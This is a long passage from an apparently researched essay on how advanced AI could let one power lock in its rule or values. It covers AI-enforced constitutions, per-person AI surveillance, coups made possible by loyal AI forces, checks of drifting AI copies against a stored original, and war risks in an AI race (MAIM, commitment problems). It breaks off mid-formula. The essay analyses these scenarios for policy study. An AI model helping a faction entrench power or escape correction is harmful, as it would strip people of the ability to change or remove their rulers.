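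New technology has also changed what people value and who holds power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would end at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point when people have invented nearly every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues think these upheavals might stop mattering earlier. If one coalition already commands huge numbers of loyal AI systems, a new invention is unlikely to make a weak faction strong enough to overthrow it.

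The last cause on their list is rebellion, which can succeed in two ways. Soldiers or security forces may launch a coup or refuse to stop one, or rebels may win even if the regime's supporters fight for it. If a regime's army and administration consisted of loyal AI systems, they would neither launch a coup nor refuse to stop one. With a large enough military advantage, the regime would also defeat any rebels.

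Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and the fact that those people could refuse has limited what rulers can do. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides within days of the first protests, and Ceaușescu fell. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI can do these jobs, a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation. This would probably lengthen the rule of dictators far more than a cure for ageing would, because more than two-thirds of those who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 were removed by insiders of their own regime.

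Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds some less obvious causes. Governments have never been able to see or control most of what happens in their territory, and droughts and other natural events have upset their plans. Better technology would help with both. He also points out that most modern governments are trying to improve society, so they do not want to freeze it. Once there is less left to improve, more of them might try to preserve it.

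### A constitution enforced by AI

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use these possibilities to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would first train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system a goal, but Finnveden and colleagues think the dominant power would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. The enforcer needs only roughly human ability. It can be slow and expensive because the power can ban competing systems, and its makers can spend years studying how it reasons. Its values need only be close to its makers', since a ruler might well prefer one slightly imperfect handover to a long line of human successors.

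The AGI then needs control over the use of force. It might run the country itself. Alternatively, the army and police could consist of AI systems and robots that obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building machines loyal to anyone else.

In the most extreme arrangement, a separate AI system would watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and at the slowest of those rates the yearly cost would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant power would need so much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it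 and from founding rival societies in space. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might need no surveillance at all, because its rulers could design most of the population, human or artificial, to support them.

Next, the power stores copies of the AGI in many places. Computers can already correct small random errors in data by storing it several times and using the version that most copies share. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk by another large factor. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies must be far apart, because an earthquake that destroys one data centre won't destroy ten on different continents.

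The working systems can still change as they learn, even with the original AGI in storage, so the final step is to reload the original from time to time and have it check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions.

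The American example also shows that an enforcer can do harm if it protects the wrong things. The constitution that Madison helped to write required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. An AI that enforced that clause as its drafters understood it would have preserved a grave injustice. Finnveden and colleagues think a better design might protect an institution from every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an enforcer would make the procedure for changing the law durable while leaving most of the law open to change.

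### The mathematics of lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all of these tools at the start. MacAskill's term "lock-in escape velocity" describes leaders who use each period of secure rule to arrange a longer one. Their control can also deepen the longer it lasts. A group might at first secure only its own position and later lock in particular laws or values, without ever having had a grand plan.

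Whether such a process can last forever depends on how quickly the risk falls. Let *h*ₙ be the chance of losing power during period *n*, given that the leaders have survived until then. Their chance of surviving every period is

*P* = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃) …

If no single risk is 100%, this product stays above zero only when the sum of the risks, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …, is finite. For small risks, the product is close to *e* raised to minus that sum, so if the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival approaches zero.

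| Risk of losing power | Chance of surviving 10 periods | 100 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by *n*) | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row the risk falls every period toward zero, but so slowly that collapse is still certain eventually. In the third row the risks add up to only 20%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods, and leaders who survive those will probably never lose power.

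Leaders who are certain to fall eventually can still stay in power for a very long time. If their risk of falling is 5% in every period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length each time, they have a 42% chance of still being in power after 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years.

An order could not last indefinitely if it faced even a small yearly risk that nobody could remove. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, an order would last a million years on average, however well it controlled its people. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to face lower risks than that. Asteroids and giant volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

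Real rulers' risk of losing power follows the required pattern only for a while. In Sandberg's data, it is high at first, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and later slowly rises again, partly because of age. AI could plausibly prevent some of that late rise. Nobody has evidence that AI could keep the risk falling fast enough for thousands of years, and such evidence cannot come from the formula.

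The process may begin long before advanced AI exists, with ordinary laws and habits sustaining a society's values until technology can preserve them indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. By writing liberal values into the Constitution, they helped those values survive, in modified but recognisable form, for more than two centuries, while the country became more powerful. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the founders will have shaped the very distant future.

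A decision to proceed carefully might also lead to more such decisions. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines that the leading country pauses AI development for one month. During that month its leaders realise that they need more time, so they extend the pause, and they keep extending it for as long as they find it useful.

### What speed adds

If progress is fast, the people in office when AGI arrives may still be in power when the tools to entrench their rule are ready. Suppose that rulers lose power at a constant rate and last 12 years on average, and that these tools are 50 years away at the ordinary pace of progress. A ruler in office today has less than a 2% chance of still being in power when they arrive. If progress is ten times faster, the tools arrive in five years and the ruler's chance rises to about 66%.

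This calculation assumes that the yearly risk to the ruler stays the same however fast technology advances. If every new technology brings its own upheaval, the yearly risk might also rise tenfold, and the chance would again be below 2%. But some risks do depend on how much time passes. Faster AI development doesn't make a ruler age faster, and it doesn't bring elections forward. A twenty-year transition includes five American presidential elections, while a one-year takeoff might include none.

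Speed also gives rulers stronger reasons to entrench themselves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that technological progress and social processes cause most wars and shifts in power. If AI accelerates both, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in power for the rest of their natural lives might therefore have to make society much more stable than it is now. That could require central enforcement of international agreements or constant checks on the AI systems that run the government. Much of the effort comes at the beginning, so leaders who had made it for the sake of a few decades might find it easy to extend the arrangement for centuries.

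Some of these measures would have good justifications. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce dangers such as easily available biological weapons. Widespread surveillance could reduce those dangers, but it would also help a government find its opponents. Treatments for ageing would give leaders a selfish motive as well, since leaders who expected to live for centuries would have much more to lose by giving up power.

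A slow transition could deliver the same tools. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only human-level AI, and it allows for a long delay between the invention of AGI and the development of systems stable enough to enforce a constitution. It also doesn't require a sudden moment of lock-in, because an institution can become more stable gradually over hundreds of years. Slow progress mainly changes who has the tools and how many people have had a chance to object. Over thirty years, several successive governments would each inherit slightly better means of control, and any of them might pass laws against misuse or decide never to give up power.

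### Whether AI systems would keep their values

The weakest part of the plan for an AI-enforced constitution is its assumption that the enforcer's goals will stay the same. Error correction can guarantee that a computer stores a program accurately and runs it correctly, but it doesn't protect against changes that come from learning. A governing AI has to learn new facts and adapt to situations its makers never imagined. If its goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, learning might not change them. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought mixed up with everything else people know, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI could be similar. The concepts used to state a goal may also change in meaning. For example, an enforcer told to protect "citizens" would have to decide whether digital copies of people count.

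They answer that the institution can be stable even if its individual AI systems are not. It can frequently reset them to a version it has tested, and it can use less experienced copies to supervise the ones that have learned the most. If copies drift in different directions, a majority vote removes the error, but voting does not help if they all drift the same way. A thousand copies of one system might all find the same bad argument convincing, just as they would all share a flaw in their original training.

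Comparison with the original is a better safeguard against shared drift, but the original has to understand a new situation before judging it, and what it learns may change the original too. A very cautious institution could avoid this problem by refusing to consider dangerous arguments, stopping research in philosophy, and even halting technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think this would work quite well on Earth, where an order could last for millions of years in complete stagnation. Stagnation would also preserve the institution's moral mistakes, because nobody could discover them.

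They regard the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption as solid, but are less sure of the argument about controlling AI systems. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say the possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. They think that if developers never learn to control AI, AI systems with other goals would probably end up ruling the world.

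The economist Robin Hanson raises a broader version of this doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, but their values change greatly. Software can also exist forever, but programs tend to become less usable as they age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that empires and legal systems decay in a similar way, and asks whether a world government would too.

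The stored copies and the checks against the original are a partial answer, since firms and cities have nothing like them. But they would preserve an institution's aims better than its competence. A world government could stay loyal to its constitution and still accumulate bad rules until it governed terribly. It might also stay in power despite this decay. Badly run firms disappear because customers go elsewhere, and decaying empires fall to stronger neighbours, but a world government would have no rivals. The same lack of competition that kept it in power might also make it worse. Hanson makes a related argument in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that stronger governance could allow societies to function with less competition and so drift further into dysfunction.

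### Competition between powers

Hanson also criticises MacAskill for mixing up two ways values might stop changing. In the first, a single power with stable values takes over the world and imposes them. In the second, nobody takes over, and competition between many groups gradually favours whichever values help their holders survive and spread. Hanson thinks a takeover would require AI to get ahead of everyone else very suddenly, and he doubts that it will. He also warns against letting central authorities limit competition to leave time for moral reflection, because they could make their own values permanent.

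A takeover depends on a large lead, which fast progress makes more likely. Competitive selection does not require such a lead and could continue through a slow transition. It could also produce a predictable result that no ruler chose. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a past example.

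Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control over its own population can still lose a war, and even if neither side attacks, the threat of attack affects what each can demand of the other. He sees three possibilities for the long run. Governments may be able to make whatever features of society they like permanent. Military competition may instead fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings. Or the future may remain open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected its diversity.

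He also gives reasons why competition might end. The first power to automate research could turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. Settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody could conquer them. MacAskill notes that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way around them. He thinks a defensive advantage that still held at technological maturity could last indefinitely, because there would be no further inventions to overturn it. The powers that had claimed territory by then could keep it, however they had acquired it.

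Karnofsky's remaining possibility is a bargain in which the major powers divide up the galaxy and promise not to attack one another. They might not have to rely on promises. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival powers could jointly build AI systems that represent a compromise between their goals, and arm those systems to enforce the compromise. Each side would have to be sure that the systems did not secretly favour the other. The powers would also have to agree on terms and build the systems before either side became strong enough to do without the bargain.

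## Why fast shifts in power can break agreements

A bargain between rival powers lasts only if each side expects the other to keep its word, and that is hardest to expect of a side about to become much stronger. Suppose two states agree to share the benefits of AI, and one expects to be able to overpower the other within a year. It can sincerely promise not to, but after that year nobody could enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. It can lead the weakening state to start a war while it still has a chance of winning.

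The idea comes from a puzzle about why wars happen. War destroys lives and property, so some division of whatever is in dispute would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions and asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach them. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has an incentive to exaggerate them, and the other is the commitment problem.

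In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argues that hidden information cannot explain every war. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted. They became more certain after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, but this made war more likely, because they were not willing to give him what he wanted. Powell also argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems. Two states that claim the same holy city could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots, with odds that matched their chances of winning it, but the loser of the draw might refuse to leave.

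### Powell's condition

In Powell's model, two sides divide a prize worth 1 every year. A payment next year is worth only a fraction *δ*, the discount factor, of the same payment now, so the whole stream of prizes is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). Let *M*₁(*t*) be what the rising side could expect to gain from a war that began in year *t*, after costs, and *M*₂(*t*) what the declining side could expect. The declining side fights if

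*M*₂(*t*) > 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most that the rising side can credibly offer. The rising side can give up all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. But from next year it won't accept less than it could win by fighting then, so it can promise only what is left of the stream after subtracting that amount, discounted by a year.

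Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10 in total and 1 this year. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the whole stream. If the declining side has a 50% chance of winning today, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If its chance will be only 10% next year, the rising side could then expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, which leaves at most 2 for the declining side, worth 1.8 today. Even if the rising side also gives up all of this year's benefit, its best credible offer is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. This is less than 4, so the declining side fights, even though the war wastes 2 that the two sides could have shared.

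If the same fall takes eight years, at five percentage points a year, the declining side never has a reason to fight.

| Declining side's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 10% in one year | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| Falls from 50% to 45%, the first of eight steps | 4 | 5.95 | Peace |
| Falls from 15% to 10%, the last of eight steps | 0.5 | 2.8 | Peace |

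One agreement that would keep the peace gives the declining side 95% of the prize in the first year. Its share then falls by five points a year to 60% in the eighth year, and is 10% from the ninth year on. Neither side could ever gain by fighting, so peace lasts in this case even though the division of the prize changes.

With these numbers, peace could also survive a change that takes less than eight years. Four yearly falls of 10 points would be slow enough, but two of 20 points would not. With two falls, the rising side can promise at most 2 from the third year on, so its best offer today is worth only about 3.5, less than the 4 the declining side can expect from fighting. Peace could survive even the sudden fall if each side lost 2 from war instead of 1, because the declining side would then get 3 from fighting and up to 3.7 from a deal. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks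 down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

He applies the condition to several other kinds of conflict. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Giving up a mountain pass can also shift power, because the state that gains the pass can use it to demand more. The condition also covers coups and civil wars, so rapid shifts can endanger constitutions as well as treaties. A faction that is strong for the moment may seize power because it does not trust its rivals to share it later.

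*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, war solves it because the winner takes everything forever. If the loser could recover and start rising again, the winner would soon face the same choice, and an attack would be worth less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known application of this logic to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the attacks could escalate from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. The threat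 of sabotage might make governments restrain their own AI projects.

A state's usual reasons to keep a promise are weaker when AI could shift power quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that breaking a treaty normally puts a country's trade and alliances at risk. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from losing either. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence.

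*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty for breaking a commitment that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. American intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it. A public pledge would therefore do little to reassure rivals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited.

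In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks MAIM's prediction into three steps. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described. The estimates are Delaney's judgements, but they show that the prediction can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

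Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage is the default. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he argues that the threat works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously, knows that the others do, and expects them to act. States have rarely attacked to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when an attack made strategic sense. North Korea, for example, correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev identify the same weakness in the general theory, since an attack that only postpones the shift in power leaves the attacker with the same problem later.

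### Would anyone really go to war over AI?

Fearon himself does not think the prospect of AGI justifies a preemptive attack. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country safely disarm another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once, without having tested the whole operation. If such a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, every step would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys or hide weapons in new places.

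In Powell's model, nuclear weapons make peace more likely because they make war more destructive and reduce how much power a rival gains from a stronger economy or better conventional forces. Fearon's example is again North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. On this view, even an enormous lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, so the one falling behind would have much less reason to start a war.

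The leaders who decide whether to attack may not see it that way. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what they believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still strike. Fearon accepts that short timelines could be destabilising because they make panicked responses more likely.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways such a war might start and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. This fits Powell's condition if the leader expects its rivals to catch up, because the leader is then the declining side and has its greatest advantage now.

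The United States was in a similar position in the early 1950s. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but worried that the permanent cost of doing so would drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not start the war, and deterrence held. Governments can therefore face strong pressure to attack preventively without doing so, though one case cannot establish how the leader in an AI race would behave.

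### When change is too fast for a response

A state can attack to prevent a shift in power only if it notices in time. According to Delaney, a takeoff that is too fast may take China by surprise, while one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff that lasts months or years would probably give China both a reason and enough time to act.

It seems to follow from Delaney's trade-off that a very fast takeoff could carry a lower risk of war than a moderately fast one, but neither Fearon's nor Powell's model supports this inference. In Powell's model, both sides foresee every shift and can fight before it happens, so a larger shift never makes peace easier. The inference holds only if the model also includes the time it takes to notice the shift and prepare an attack. For example, a government that needs three months to do both cannot stop a takeoff that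 is over in six weeks.

The takeoff also has to be a surprise. A government that expected to have only a few weeks to respond would have a reason to attack before the takeoff began, perhaps while its rival was still building data centres. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say nothing, they leave those leaders unprepared.

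Sarah Kreps also thinks faster development could be more stable, but for a different reason. In her essay for the 2025 collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals can do or intend. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. Faster progress would shorten such a period, provided governments could observe one another's tests and computing power.

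Kreps wants rivals to see one another's progress, but the inference from Delaney's trade-off, that a takeoff too fast to stop would prevent war, holds only if rivals do not see it coming. Openness also addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. It can correct a mistaken belief that a rival is about to become dominant, but if the belief is true, openness confirms it and gives the other side reason to act now. Competition may also reduce the transparency Kreps assumes. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that a race makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that the pace of change makes international crises likely.

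Even if a very fast takeoff avoided war, the result might be bad. The rival would have lost its chance to resist, and the leader could impose whatever order it liked. Because nobody had been able to bargain over that order, it might last a long time no matter how it treated the people living under it.

### Making promises credible

Agreements have a better chance if the parties can slow the shift in power or make promises that will still hold afterwards. Delaney thinks a standoff based on sabotage could last for years only if each side could verify what the other was doing. Otherwise, both would be tempted to secretly race to build superintelligence. China might accept limits on its AI in return for limits on American AI, since a government worried enough to attack data centres would probably also be willing to slow down.

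Verification works best before either side becomes dominant, while rivals can still respond if inspectors report that a country is training a forbidden system. Once that country has a decisive advantage, inspectors can report the violation, but nobody can do much about it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. One such step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow. Delaney adds that these systems would have to block attempts to build a replacement without the safeguard, and he doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. Rivals would also need to trust that the rules worked and that the United States was not hiding another system.

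Patell and Guest think promises are hardest to make credible when everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power. But in practice, rival governments would be unsure whether AI can provide such power, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it against them. A modest reassurance might then keep them from starting a war. The promise also might not have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up. A slower or more evenly shared takeoff makes that expectation more reasonable.

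Some methods of preventing an attack undermine others. Mueller notes that a country can protect its data centres so well that an attack looks hopeless, or leave them exposed to reassure its rivals, but it cannot fully do both. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the United States and its AI industry more resilient, however fast AI advances, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Resilience would reduce what a rival could gain from sabotage without depending on the rival's trust, but the rival would still fear what the United States might do with its AI.

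A credible promise of restraint would protect bad governments as well as good ones. If the United States convinced its rivals that it would never use AI to overthrow them, it would lower the risk of a catastrophic war. But it would also give up one way to remove oppressive governments, when AI might be making them harder to remove from within.

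## Whether faster growth shortens the life of an order

Economic growth can bring down an order without any rival attacking it, because growth changes who holds power within a society. When most wealth came from farming, landowners dominated most governments, but they lost much of that power to manufacturers and wage earners as industry grew. If AI made economies grow many times faster, such shifts might come so quickly that no order lasted long. The case for expecting such growth rests partly on the history of the world economy, which Robin Hanson describes as a series of accelerations.

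### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years using 54 data points. Most come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated early output from population. That method is reasonable for periods when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, because extra output then mainly fed extra people. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

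Earlier researchers had usually fitted a single curve of ever-accelerating growth. Hanson divided history into *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at regular intervals. To join an old mode *x* to a new mode *y*, he used the formula

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

A high value of *a* makes the change of mode abrupt, and a value near zero makes it gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. It was only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which were activities that helped each other.

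| Mode | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 480-fold (8.9 doublings) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold (7.6 doublings) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 590-fold by 2000 (9.2 doublings) |

The model dates industry so late because it counts much of the twentieth-century economy as part of the old mode. A simpler model, which adds the modes together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years but requires an extra mode before industry. In the final version of the paper, Hanson concludes that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

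### An era that lasts months

The length of an era is roughly its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Farming went through 7.6 doublings of 909 years each, so its era lasted about 6,900 years. If a new mode of growth doubled output every month and ran for a similar number of doublings, say eight or nine, it would last eight or nine months.

Hanson's preferred model implies an even shorter time. If growth sped up by as much as in past transitions, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and nine doublings would take less than five months. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, started from the 15-year doubling time and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. It put the new doubling time at a week to a month, although his starting figures give three weeks to three months.

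Hanson thinks the most likely cause of faster growth would be *ems*, computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. Factories could make ems as quickly as they make machines. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) suggests that the em era might last only a year or two. But a typical em would think a thousand times faster than a human, so ems would experience the era as one or two thousand years. An em could serve what felt like a four-year term of office in a day and a half. An economy that doubled every month would seem to ems to double every 83 years, which is slower than the world economy seems to humans to grow now.

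Humans would live through the same era at ordinary speed. Hanson also expects some ems to retire and run very slowly because that costs less. He notes that instability in em civilisation would limit how long these retirees could expect to live, since so much would happen in that civilisation during a few of their years.

### Whether change or time wears institutions out

A short era means a short-lived order only if institutions wear out with the amount of change they undergo rather than with the number of years they last. Hanson comes closest to this premise in *The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that each growth mode has had a cycle lasting about a quarter to a third of its doubling time. Foragers had ice ages every 100,000 years, farmers had empires that rose and fell over two or three centuries, and industrial economies have business cycles of about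 five years. A mode that doubled output every month would then have a cycle of about a week. Hanson says he has no idea why the pattern holds.

The pattern gives the premise little support because it compares different kinds of events. Changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of ice ages regardless of what foragers do, and a recession rarely brings down a regime. If the rule applied to empires in every era, those of the industrial era would have lasted three to five years. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, and world output has doubled about seven times in that period. At the farming era's pace, seven doublings would have taken more than 6,000 years.

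A more plausible assumption is that both time and change bring risk. Let *c* be the risk per year that has nothing to do with growth, *r* the risk added by each doubling of output, and *D* the doubling time in years. The yearly hazard rate is then

*h* = *c* + *r*/*D*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *c* is 0.5% and *r* is 5%.

| Output doubles every | Average life of an order | Time for nine doublings | Chance of surviving all nine |
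|---|---|---|---|
| 900 years | 198 years | 8,100 years | Practically zero |
| 25 years | 143 years | 225 years | 21% |
| Month | 20 months | 9 months | 64% |

Faster growth greatly shortens the order's average life, but it also makes the order more likely to last until the end of the era. The risk from change over nine doublings is the same at any speed, and a faster era leaves less time for other causes to end the order.

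This result depends on a doubling being no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If people had only a month to adjust to changes that would otherwise take 25 years, each doubling might do much more damage. If each doubling were four times as dangerous, the chance of surviving nine monthly doublings would fall to 16%, which is lower than in the slower case.

Output may also be a poor measure of upheaval. Hanson expects em economies to grow mainly by adding workers and machines, with innovation mattering less than it does today. A society that made a thousand copies of everything it had would double its output ten times, but perhaps with less disruption than if new inventions had driven the growth. Great changes can also happen without affecting growth rates. *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, another post on Hanson's blog, gives the example of writing. By about 2,500 years ago, writing was common enough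 to bring major religious changes around the world, yet the farming economy kept growing at the same rate.

### Orders that lived through industrialisation

The English Parliament dates from the thirteenth century and the Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, so both have survived the change from farming to industry. Universities have lasted especially well. According to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal*, Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted 75 Western institutions founded before 1520 that had survived intact, and 60 of them were universities.

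The institutions that survived often kept their form but not their distribution of power. Landowners controlled Parliament in 1800. Reforms between 1832 and 1928 gave the vote to nearly all adults, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. The Church kept its hierarchy and most of its doctrine but lost the Papal States, which it had ruled for over a thousand years. In both cases, offices and procedures lasted longer than control over land and people. Many people would consider the changes in Parliament an improvement, but those changes ended the order that its eighteenth-century members wanted to preserve.

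Other orders fell after coming under foreign pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns had ruled Japan for 250 years when American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853, and they lost power within 15 years. China's Qing dynasty fell in 1912, after repeated defeats by industrial powers. Neither country had industrialised much when that pressure began, so a new growth mode can threaten an order before the order's own economy has changed.

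A list of survivors also leaves out institutions that failed, such as the 18 of Germany's 35 universities in 1789 that disappeared during the revolutionary period that followed. Industrialisation is unlikely to explain these closures, because most of Germany had not yet industrialised. War and political revolution are more likely causes, and they belong to the part of the risk that does not depend on growth.

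These cases are also a weak guide to a much faster transition. The agricultural revolution took a few millennia and the industrial one a few centuries, so Parliament had almost a hundred years to extend the vote. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* estimates that if the next transition were as gradual in relative terms as the Industrial Revolution, then within three years of the first clear signs, output would be doubling every year. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

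### Weak data and continuous acceleration

Three modes are very few to generalise from, and the evidence for the early ones is poor. DeLong's population figures back to 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Open Philanthropy quotes their defence of their method: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Studies of hunter-gatherers cast doubt on whether hunting was a steady mode. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) compares several kinds of evidence. Radiocarbon records from Australia and North America, covering parts of the last 40,000 years, imply growth of about 0.04% a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years rather than 224,000. Hunter-gatherer populations observed by anthropologists often grow by 1% to 3% a year, fast enough to turn 100 people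 into billions in under 2,000 years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen think that populations repeatedly boomed and crashed, and that radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to show it. An era with almost no net growth could therefore have been full of upheaval for the people living in it.

Hanson's preferred model has also fit the data poorly since he published it. It implies that world output should have been growing by nearly 6% a year around 2020. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

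David Roodman proposes continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. In his model, leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate depends on the level of output *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

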